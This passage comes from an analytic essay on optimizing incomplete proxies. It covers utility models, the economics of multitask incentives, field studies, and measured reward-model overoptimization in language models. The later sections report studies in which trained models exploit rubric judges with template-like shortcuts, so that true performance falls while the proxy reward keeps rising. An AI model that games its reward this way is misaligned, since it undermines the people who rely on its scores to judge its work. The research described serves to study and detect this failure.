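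The same researchers came to see primordial value as a problem, because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replace both baselines. *Baseline value* is the expected value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with people's preferences. To make this precise, they draw the events from the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

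V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

At η = 0 this covers any performance no better than the baseline. At η = 1 the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary world. They illustrate the idea with a player who has spent a long time building a city in the game *Minecraft*. A random arrangement of blocks almost certainly contains no city, but it is still much better than the worst possible arrangement, which might be a city of giant spiders if the player is afraid of spiders. They reject the worst case, which Cross and colleagues use as the reference, because it describes a malicious agent, whereas the usual worry about misaligned AI is that it causes harm as a by-product.

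Baseline value also includes the improvements people would make without the optimizer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves these out because only the optimizer changes the world, so without deployment everything stays as it is. Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 for a small grid world, of which 4.1 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from later improvements by people. An agent that achieved 6 would look helpful compared with the starting state, but people would have done better without it.

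Their scale suits complicated worlds better than simple ones. In the running example, a random split of the 100 units has an average utility of 3.61, which is as good as an even split of 74 units. If we take that as the orthogonal value, a fall from 80 units to 74 counts as catastrophic to the highest degree, which is absurd. The researchers say it isn't clear why anyone should regard the drop in their grid world as a catastrophe. The definition makes sense where a random arrangement would destroy nearly everything people value, as in *Minecraft*.

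Another measure divides the loss against the optimum by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Marklund and colleagues cite Fluri and co-authors (2025), who use this ratio. In the running example, with both floors at 1, it is 0.41. If both floors fall together towards zero, the loss grows without limit but the ratio only approaches 0.5, because the worst feasible state gets worse twice as fast as the state the optimizer reaches.

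### Matching the baseline to the decision

Someone deciding whether to deploy an optimizer should measure the loss against what would happen without it. This baseline is the status quo or, if the world is already changing, the expected course of events. At (2, 2) in Neth's example, deployment helps, and the loss of 2.4 against the optimum is a reason to refuse it only if there is some way to get closer to the optimum.

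The loss against the optimum becomes relevant when it is possible to find and maximize true utility at some cost, measured on the same scale as utility. Neth's rule is that doing so is better than optimizing the proxy if and only if the cost is less than the loss against the optimum (at equality the two are equally good). The rule omits a third option, leaving the world alone, which can be better than both. The next table assumes a cost of 1.

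| Option | Result from (3, 3) | Result from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 6 | 4 |
| Optimize the proxy | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Pay 1 and maximize true utility | 5.64 | 5.64 |

At (2, 2), paying is the best choice, and would be at any cost below 2.4. At (3, 3), paying is better than optimizing the proxy, as Neth's rule implies, but doing nothing is better still. A complete objective can bring an improvement of at most 0.64 there, so it is worth no more than that.

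Deciding when to stop requires another comparison, with the highest true utility already reached. An optimizer that starts at (2, 2) has spare resources, so it can first raise x to 4 without changing y, which brings true utility to 6. If it then continues to (4.25, 0), it ends 0.25 above its starting utility but 1.75 below the utility it had at (4, 2). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats the largest fall in true reward during a run as a separate quantity because a run can be worth starting and still go on too long.

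## Checking whether omitted attributes compete for the same resources

Theorem 1's argument works only if lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for raising an attribute the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee this by assuming a single constraint function C that increases in every attribute.

The same assumption implies that any attribute can be reduced without reducing the others. If (50, 50) is feasible, so is (50, 1), because lowering one attribute without raising any other lowers C. Real attributes are sometimes harder to separate. Bees kept for honey also pollinate orchards, whether or not anyone pays for the pollination.

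### Four ways two attributes can be related

The cases below show what difference this makes by changing only the constraint in the running example. In each case, the world starts at (20, 80), where true utility is 3.69. The floor of y is 1, and the optimizer maximizes x.

| Relation between x and y | Constraint | Where the optimizer ends | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared budget | x + y ≤ 100 | (99, 1) | 2.30 |
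| Separate budgets | x ≤ 60 and y ≤ 80 | x = 60, y anywhere from 1 to 80 | 2.05 to 4.24 |
| Joint production | x ≤ 60 and y = 60 + x | (60, 120) | 4.44 |
| Direct obstruction | x + y/2 ≤ 60 | (59.5, 1) | 2.04 |

With a shared budget, y falls because the optimizer stops spending on it.

Suppose the budgets are separate, so that x needs machine time, y needs staff time, and neither resource can replace the other. Lowering y frees staff time, which can't be used to raise x, so the exchange argument fails and the model no longer determines where y ends. People gain if y stays near 80, but they are worse off than at the start if it ends below about 27.

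Without competition, the optimizer gains nothing by either reducing or maintaining y. Suppose y is the condition of a building that loses a tenth of its remaining value every year without upkeep. Staff have time for the upkeep, but using that time would not raise x, so the optimizer may leave it idle. After 11 years y is down to 25, and people are worse off than when they started. The optimizer may also damage y by accident, since it can take the easiest route to a high x even if that wrecks the building.

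Joint production gives the best result in the table. Each extra unit of x comes with an extra unit of y, so an optimizer that maximizes x also raises y to its maximum. This protects y only as long as x can't be made without it.

As an example of obstruction, suppose x is the output of a solar farm and y is the surrounding woodland. The trees use none of the farm's resources, but each unit of woodland shades the panels and reduces output by half a unit. The constraint x + y/2 ≤ 60 increases in both attributes, so Theorem 1 applies just as it does to a shared budget. The practical remedies differ, however. Giving y its own protected budget stops the attributes from competing for a shared one, but it doesn't protect the woodland, because the trees still shade the panels. The optimizer does have to act to remove the trees, so the woodland survives if felling a unit of it uses more output than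 the half unit gained.

Budgets that are almost separate are no safer in the long run than a shared one. Suppose staff can run the machines, but so badly that giving up a unit of y allows only 0.01 more units of x. The optimizer then ends at (60.79, 1), having given up 79 units of y for 0.79 units of x. True utility is 2.05, the worst outcome in the separate-budgets case. How strongly two attributes compete affects where y ends only if the optimizer stops early or if moving resources costs something.

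Critics object that the model assumes the trade-offs it is supposed to investigate. They are right that the theorems can't be evidence that trade-offs are common, since C increases in every attribute by assumption. The theorems therefore apply only to cases where trade-offs are unavoidable. Some critics also claim that the assumption is false more often than not, but this is an empirical claim that needs a survey of real cases to support it. The example with badly run machines also shows that the theorem requires little competition.

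### Proxies that are safe until the optimizer improves

A more detailed objection is that an optimizer can't freely vary the things people care about, even though they could in principle vary independently. Among the states that are easy to reach, many of these things rise and fall together. It is hard to raise one without raising another, harder still to raise two without a third, and so on. One reason is that an agent chooses actions rather than states, and it has far fewer independent ways to act than the world has attributes, so each action affects many attributes at once.

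"Hard" here means that separating the attributes takes skill. At any given level of capability, a proxy can therefore be somewhat wrong and still lead to roughly the right outcome, but the tolerable error shrinks as capability grows.

In a small example, an optimizer with 100 hours has at first found only one method, which produces (x, y) = (50, 50). Later it finds a shortcut that produces (60, 25), and then another that produces (86, 5). At (50, 50), an extra unit of y is worth the same as an extra unit of x, so the correct proxy near that point is x + y. A proxy of the form x + wy gives y a weight of w, so omitting y means setting w to 0.

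| Methods the optimizer knows | Result of maximizing x alone | True utility | Weight on y that keeps the optimizer at (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary method | (50, 50) | 3.91 | Any, including 0 |
| The ordinary method and the first shortcut | (60, 25) | 3.66 | More than 0.4 |
| All three | (86, 5) | 3.03 | More than 0.8 |

If a designer chose a weight of 0.5 and tested the proxy on an optimizer that had found only the first shortcut, they would see no problem. Once the optimizer found the second shortcut, the same proxy would lead to (86, 5).

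The natural reply is that stronger optimizers find ways to separate attributes that used to go together. In the traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, the trained cars kept traffic fast but lengthened commutes by blocking the on-ramps. The objection already allows for this. Its hopeful conclusion depends on proxies also becoming more accurate as capability grows, which may happen if systems learn their objectives from people. Whether a proxy stays within its margin then depends on whether its accuracy improves faster than optimizers' ability to separate attributes.

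Neither side can settle by argument alone whether accuracy will keep up. Some who expect the worst argue that the optimists have the burden of proof, because accuracy falls behind in more possible worlds than it keeps up in. But we can infer little from the number of worlds without some idea of how likely each one is.

The disagreement with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is mostly about what happens during optimization, since their optimizer can eventually reach every feasible state and so exhaust any margin of error. The objection affects the end point only if some attributes cannot be separated, as in the joint-production case. Otherwise, it is a reason to think that an incomplete proxy can work well for a long time, and that its good record will be weak evidence of how it will perform with a much stronger optimizer.

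### Paying for one task out of two

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply to AI a result from contract economics about a worker whose employer can measure only one of two tasks. The result comes partly from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which models a worker who divides effort between tasks to maximize pay minus the personal cost of the work. The result depends on how effort on one task changes the cost of effort on the other.

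One of their examples is a teacher who covers both basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they cannot. Suppose the teacher would spend 10 hours on each without a bonus. Let a be the change in hours on basic skills and b the change for thinking skills, and let the burden of departing from the preferred hours be ½a² + ½b² + cab. More work on one task makes the other more burdensome if c is positive and easier if c is negative.

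The school now pays a bonus of 3 for each hour's worth of basic skills. The teacher adds hours until the marginal cost of basic skills equals 3 and adjusts the other task until its marginal cost is zero.

| Relation between the tasks | c | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 14 | 8 |
| They are independent | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| They are complements | −0.5 | 14 | 12 |

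The bonus draws effort away from thinking skills, the unmeasured task, only when the two tasks compete. Even then, thinking skills lose only 2 hours out of 10, because the teacher becomes more reluctant to shift effort the further it moves from the preferred balance. The shift grows as the two kinds of effort become more interchangeable, and when c reaches about 0.86, the same bonus reduces effort on thinking skills to zero.

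Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how large the bonus should be. If measurement is exact, or the teacher does not mind risk, their formula reduces to

best bonus rate = B₁ − dB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. With B₁ = 3 and B₂ = 2, the best rate is 2 if the tasks compete as in the table (d = 0.5), 3 if they are independent and 4 if they are complements. If the unmeasured hour is worth 6 and the tasks compete, the best bonus is zero, however accurate the test is.

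Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition covers an extreme case that closely resembles Theorem 1. A home contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which the owner can't. The two kinds of effort are perfectly interchangeable, so the contractor cares only about total hours. For a flat wage, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and split them however the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor will spend all of those hours on punctuality. They assume that the job is worthless without attention to detail, so the best contract pays no bonus.

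So unmeasured effort drops to its floor when shifting it to measured work is no burden to the worker and the worker has no other motive to supply it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimizer always meets both conditions, because its only objective is the proxy, with no penalty for effort, but people seldom meet both. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that workers enjoy their work up to a point, and they note that what people do without incentive pay can matter a lot when a job has several parts.

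### How far unrewarded work fell in practice

Field studies of human workers can test whether measured and unmeasured tasks compete, and how much performance on the unmeasured ones falls. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China, who did jobs such as packing alarm devices and assembling clock parts. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5 percent of the products and did not trace defects to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every product.

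After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day with a bonus for output above an hourly target and about a day with only an encouraging letter. A random half of the workers got the bonus first. The bonus was roughly 40 percent of normal pay and raised output by 16 percent compared with the letter alone.

The average defect rate, meaning defects as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, was 0.9 percent at baseline, 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the rate by 72 percent relative to the letter, but workers still avoided more than 98 percent of possible mistakes, and output net of defects went up.

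The effect also depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. Workers on a flat hourly wage produced 29 percent more under the bonus than with the letter, and their defect rate nearly doubled. Those already on piece rates (pay per unit produced) raised output by only about 4 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. The journal version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern. The piece-rate workers may have traded some quality for speed long before the experiment, so the result doesn't show that quality and quantity were independent for them. The researchers also could not assign the normal pay system at random, so other differences between the factories might explain part of the gap.

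Earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality, but Hong and colleagues point out that in many of them someone was watching the unrewarded work or penalizing mistakes. Windshield installers on piece rates, for example, had to redo faulty work at their own expense. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce that quality. A worker who worries about an employer's opinion is in effect optimizing more than the bonus formula, so these studies are poor tests of what happens to an attribute that is truly omitted.

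A much larger and longer-running scheme was the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework, introduced in 2004, which linked up to a quarter of family doctors' income to targets such as recording blood pressure and prescribing certain drugs. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) compared 23 rewarded activities with 19 unrewarded ones at 148 English practices. The study projected trends from the three years to March 2003 and checked how far actual care departed from them.

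In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities were above their projected levels, and the unrewarded ones showed no overall change. By the third year, unrewarded measurement activities were 5.6 percentage points below projection. Unrewarded prescribing was also below projection, though results varied widely between activities.

Care still improved in absolute terms. Among patients with peripheral arterial disease, for instance, the share with a recent cholesterol measurement recorded rose from 31 percent in 2002–03, before the scheme, to 54 percent in 2006–07. That was about ten points below the 64 percent projected from the earlier trend.

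The trend is an uncertain baseline because the scheme started everywhere at once, leaving no practices as controls. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* and found that the typical rewarded activity was 6.1 points above trend after one year but only 0.7 points above it after three. For the 19 unrewarded activities, which come from the study by Doran and colleagues, the median change was zero after one year and a fall of 1.9 points after three. If even rewarded care fell back towards its old trend, part of the shortfall in unrewarded care may come from projecting rapid improvement too far ahead.

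Ho and colleagues also found signs of complementarity. When doctors were paid to record risk factors or advise smokers to quit in one group of patients, they sometimes also did more of the same in groups the payments did not cover. A practice that sets up a routine for some patients can easily apply it to others.

A larger drop followed when the scheme stopped paying for activities it had previously rewarded. Three years later, the 31 activities in the review with data were typically 12.8 points lower than expected. Competition is not the only possible cause. Recorded quality also fell in Scotland after NHS Scotland dropped all the scheme's payments in 2016, when the scheme no longer rewarded any care that could draw effort away. This fits the case of separate budgets, where y can decline simply because nothing supports it. Some of the drop is probably due to doctors recording less rather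 than patients receiving worse care.

In both settings, unrewarded work declined slightly but stayed far above its minimum. This is good evidence that incomplete incentives don't always cause a collapse, but it doesn't test Theorem 1. The factory bonus lasted only one day. The doctors' payments stopped rising once a practice reached a set threshold, which most practices did for most targets in the first year, so beyond that point the proxy was no longer strictly increasing. Both groups also had reasons to do unrewarded work well, such as professional standards and habit, that an optimizer pursuing only a proxy would lack.

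## Finding the point where proxy gains start to lower true utility

When an omitted attribute competes with a proxy attribute for resources, optimizing the proxy can still raise true utility for a while. It does so as long as the next unit of resource would add more to true utility through the proxy attribute than through the omitted one.

### Comparing sensitivities

Suppose the optimizer has no spare resources and moves a small amount r from y to x. The extra x raises true utility by r times the sensitivity of x, because sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource. The lost y lowers it by r times the sensitivity of y. So

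change in true utility = r × (sensitivity of x − sensitivity of y).

The move raises true utility while x has the higher sensitivity. At the turning point, the two sensitivities are equal. If x keeps growing and its sensitivity drops below y's, each further move lowers true utility. The optimizer continues because the proxy rises both before and after this point.

In the running example, the sensitivities are 1/(2x) and 1/(2y), and they are equal at (50, 50).

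| x | y | Sensitivity of x | Sensitivity of y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 3.69 |
| 35 | 65 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 3.86 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 3.91 |
| 65 | 35 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 3.86 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 3.40 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 2.30 |

The first 30 units that the optimizer moves raise true utility by 0.22, and the next 30 cancel that gain. The last 19 units lower true utility by 1.39, about six times the initial gain.

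This path assumes that the optimizer wastes nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an optimizer could also raise x by a tiny amount while destroying a great deal of y, which improves the proxy but lowers true utility from the first step. For an efficient optimizer, they prove that small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility if the proxy values its own attributes as true utility does at the start, and each of them has a higher sensitivity than every omitted attribute. This guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the starting state, and in the running example it stops holding at or before x = 50.

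### One peak, several peaks or none

If true utility is strictly concave, meaning concave with no straight stretches, its slope falls all the way along a straight budget line. It can then change from positive to negative only once, so there can be only one peak.

Strict concavity doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will pass the peak, which also depends on the starting point and the attributes' minimum values. Without concavity, true utility can fall first and then rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of methods that select among a model's outputs, lists four possible shapes for the true reward as optimization gets stronger. All four can occur with two attributes and the constraint x + y ≤ 100.

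| Shape | True utility function | Start | Floor of y | True utility along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | ½ ln x + ½ ln y | (20, 80) | 60 | 3.69 → 3.89 |
| Rise, then fall | ½ ln x + ½ ln y | (20, 80) | 1 | 3.69 → 3.91 → 2.30 |
| Immediate decline | ½ ln x + ½ ln y | (60, 40) | 1 | 3.89 → 2.30 |
| Fall, then rise | x² + y² | (20, 80) | 1 | 6,800 → 5,000 → 9,802 |

In the last row, each extra unit of an attribute is worth more than the one before, so an even split is the worst way to use the budget. Stopping the optimizer when true utility began to fall would miss the later gain.

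You also can't infer much from a turning point about how far true utility can drop. Suppose true utility is √x + √y and both floors are zero. Along the path from (20, 80), true utility again peaks at (50, 50), rising from 13.4 to 14.1. It returns to 13.4 at (80, 20) and then falls to 10, where y reaches zero. If true utility is log x + log y instead, the peak is in the same place, but the possible fall grows without limit as the floor of y approaches zero, because log y goes to minus infinity while √y only falls to zero.

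### Turning points without diminishing returns

If some resources are unused at the start, true utility can rise and then fall even when the utility, proxy and constraint are all linear. Suppose true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, the constraint is 1.5x + y ≤ 30, and the starting state is (0, 10). The optimizer can first raise x to about 13.3 without lowering y, which raises true utility from 10 to about 23.3. After that, each extra unit of x reduces y by 1.5 units, so true utility falls, reaching 20 at (20, 0).

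*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism in many dimensions. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every reward function is linear on it.

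An optimizer that follows the steepest ascent of the proxy first moves in a straight line. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, this movement increases both. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face, which may lower the true reward. The path usually meets many faces, and the true reward may start to fall at each turn. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely this is.

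To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and environments with random transitions. For each one they drew two random reward functions, treated the first as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points, the true reward dropped below an earlier peak. That figure depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems get worse. The losses in these experiments are also bounded, because a finite environment with discounted rewards has a worst possible policy.

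### The content-recommendation example

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommendation system, the turning point comes from rising marginal costs. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, so one more unit of any of them always adds 1. But the constraint limits the sum of their squares to 100, so an attribute at level s has a marginal cost of 2s and a sensitivity of 1/(2s), the same formula as in the running example.

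Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a starting state with high diversity and well-being. In the table below, revenue and engagement start at 3, the proxy is their sum, and the optimizer takes resources equally from diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
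| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.40 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The final step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86. Just before the end, the loss per unit of proxy gain grows without limit, because resources taken from an attribute near zero add almost nothing to the proxy. The total loss is still finite, with true utility ending 5.86 below the optimum and 4.7 below this starting point.

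From other starting points, true utility can rise instead of fall. If all four attributes start at 3, it rises from 12 to 14.14. If they all start at about 3.54, it ends where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots show true utility ending below its initial level for every pair of proxy attributes, but this is because the starting point is favourable. Their theorem on unlimited loss does not explain the result, since it does not cover a constraint that stops increasing below zero.

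With more than two attributes, the peak also depends on which omitted attribute the optimizer draws on first. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3, diversity at 8 and well-being at 4.24, for a true utility of 18.2. If the optimizer draws on well-being until none is left, true utility rises to 18.4 and then falls to 16.5. When the optimizer then draws on diversity, which is still plentiful, true utility rises to 17.3 before falling to 14.14. True utility therefore peaks twice on this path, even though the optimizer wastes nothing and the model has only one optimum.

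### Curves for learned reward models

The best-known measurements of such curves come from language models. A reward model is a neural network that learns from comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when a language model optimizes a reward model's predictions too hard.

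Human judgments were too expensive to trace a whole curve, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against each proxy with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

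They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score R set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results well:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance to its peak. Gold scores declined less with larger proxy models and were higher with more training data. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

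True utility peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which seems to count against the idea that more capable optimizers reach the peak sooner. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they say that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

They link their results to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and write that the β term, "in the limit of optimization, results in an unbounded loss of utility". The formula implies this, but the loss in the experiment can't be unbounded. Even at n = 60,000, d is only about 3.2. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and the average gold score can't fall below the score of the worst one. The formula must therefore break down somewhere beyond the measured range.

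Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports them for methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fits there too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The turning point therefore depends partly on the amount of comparison data,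 and it moves outward slowly as that amount grows.

### Which errors bend the curve

True utility does not always peak and then fall when an imperfect proxy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so optimizing the proxy does no harm.

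Random noise does not have to cause a decline either. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average, so further optimization still helps. Since the measured gold scores did fall, there must have been some other kind of error. The researchers mainly suspect a relation that holds in the training data but fails outside it. For example, longer answers may be better in the data, so a proxy that rewards length works until answers become far too long.

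*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on mathematical work in which the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on how common extreme values are. If very large errors in the proxy are rarer than very large true rewards, optimization stays useful. If such errors are more common, they produce most of the highest proxy scores, and further optimization may achieve nothing or do harm. In some cases the expected true reward falls without limit. Maier and colleagues regard the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves so many things people care about unconstrained. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions, and the number of unconstrained attributes doesn't by itself determine how common extreme errors are.

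### Evidence from recent language models

Several 2026 studies look at training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the share met, weighted by importance.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions from a different benchmark, and both the training judge and a stronger judge graded the answers. For the largest model, the stronger judge's medical score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 percent at step 600. Smaller models' scores also declined.

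| Model size (parameters) | Medical: peak | Medical: average over steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The stronger judge can also make errors. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down and could not make that curve fall while the training judge's rose. They concede that this could happen if the errors change as the model changes. They also checked which criteria the training judge wrongly accepted and how the answers changed, and the results point towards template-like shortcuts.

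*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compares training with a weak judge and with a strong one. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters trained with the weak judge reached its best score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, though it still scored higher than before training. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. Much of the decline therefore came from the weak judge misapplying the criteria rather than from criteria missing from the rubric.

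The same study also has evidence that more closely fits the case of an omitted attribute. Evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but evaluators without a rubric preferred the original, even when the training used the strong judge. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded heavily, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link to the rubrics' design as a correlation, so it supports the explanation that omitted attributes caused the result but doesn't prove it.

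Not every run shows an initial gain. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 percent at step 15 to 44 percent at step 30 and 33 percent at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. Any peak must have come before step 15. On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy was 43 points lower after training than before: 141 answers changed from right to wrong, and 4 from wrong to right. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), in contrast, finds the usual rise and fall when best-of-n sampling selects answers to mathematics problems.

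These experiments show that true performance, or a good substitute for it, can peak and then decline while a proxy improves. They can't show that the loss is unlimited, because a score from 0 to 100 percent can't fall below 0 and a finite run covers only a finite amount of optimization. Concluding that the loss is unlimited requires an assumption about utility beyond the measured range.

### Why the peak is hard to notice in time

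The proxy alone doesn't reveal the turning point. In the running example, x passes 50 as smoothly as it passed 40, and only a comparison with y would show that the exchange has stopped being worthwhile. Similarly, in all four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, the training judge's reward peaked at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation interval of it, so the reward gave no sign that performance had begun to fall under the weak judge.

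Measuring true utility directly is of limited help in finding the peak, because the curve is flat near it. In the running example, people at any point between x = 40 and x = 60 are at least as well off as they would be with 98 units split evenly, compared with 100 at the optimum. A noisy survey could easily miss a difference that small, so the optimizer may be well past the peak by the time the decline is obvious.

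Delays make this worse. Suppose x rises by one unit a week, but surveys report y as it was 30 weeks earlier, perhaps because neglected maintenance takes that long to show. Measured utility then peaks at x = 65 instead of 50. With a delay of 60 weeks, it peaks at x = 80, where true utility has already fallen back to its starting level. Maier and colleagues mention a related difficulty with recommender systems, which change their users' behaviour over time, so the relation between the proxy and the goal can change during optimization.

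They also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require a formal description of the true goal. That seems generally right, though an outside measure can find the peak after the optimizer has passed it, as the stronger judges did. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability that the same model assigned to those answers without it. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference judges' score in every run. But it depends on the rubric, and under the strong judge it kept improving to the end of training, even though evaluators without a rubric preferred the original model.

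## Checking what utility does as an omitted attribute nears zero

How far true utility falls after its peak depends on what the last units of the omitted attribute are worth. Two easily confused properties of a utility function matter here. A function meets the *Inada condition* if marginal utility grows without limit as the attribute approaches zero. It is *unbounded below at zero* if utility itself falls without limit as the attribute approaches zero.

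With diminishing returns, if utility falls to minus infinity as the attribute nears zero, marginal utility must rise to infinity, because a curve can't drop infinitely far over a finite stretch unless it gets steeper without limit. The converse is false, since marginal utility can rise to infinity while utility approaches a finite value.

### What Inada's conditions were for

The conditions come from the theory of economic growth, where they describe production rather than utility. In *Do Inada Conditions imply Cobb-Douglas Asymptotic Behavior* (2015), de la Fonteijne traces them to Hirofumi Uzawa, who proved in the early 1960s that certain conditions guarantee equilibrium in a two-sector model economy. Ken-Ichi Inada made those conditions explicit in 1963. In *On the Stability of Growth Equilibria in Two-Sector Models* (1971), Inada called Uzawa's results "surprisingly simple and clear"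 for such complex models and thought that how they depended on the assumptions deserved closer study.

*Growth Models with Exogenous Saving Rates (the Solow–Swan Model)*, a chapter of Barro and Sala-i-Martin's textbook *Economic Growth* (2004), shows what the Inada conditions achieve in a simpler model with one sector. People invest a fixed share of output, and a fixed share of the capital wears out. The Inada conditions require the extra output from one more unit of capital to grow without limit as capital approaches zero, and to shrink towards zero as capital grows. Labour has to meet the same two conditions. An economy with very little capital then always invests more than it loses to wear, and one with a great deal always invests less, so capital settles at a single positive level.

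Suppose output per worker is √k, where k is capital per worker, and each year people invest 5 percent of output while 10 percent of the capital wears out. At k = 0.01, investment is 0.005 and wear is 0.001, so capital grows. At k = 1, investment is 0.05 and wear is 0.1, so capital shrinks. The two balance at k = 0.25. If output is k/(1 + k) instead, a unit of capital never adds more than 1 to output. Investment is then always less than 5 percent of the capital stock, while wear is 10 percent, so capital shrinks towards zero from any starting point.

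The conditions therefore help to keep an economy away from zero, but they don't make zero infinitely bad. Output without capital is zero, and de la Fonteijne includes this, as f(0) = 0, in a modern list of the conditions. The square root meets every condition on that list, but ln k and −1/k don't, because neither equals zero at k = 0.

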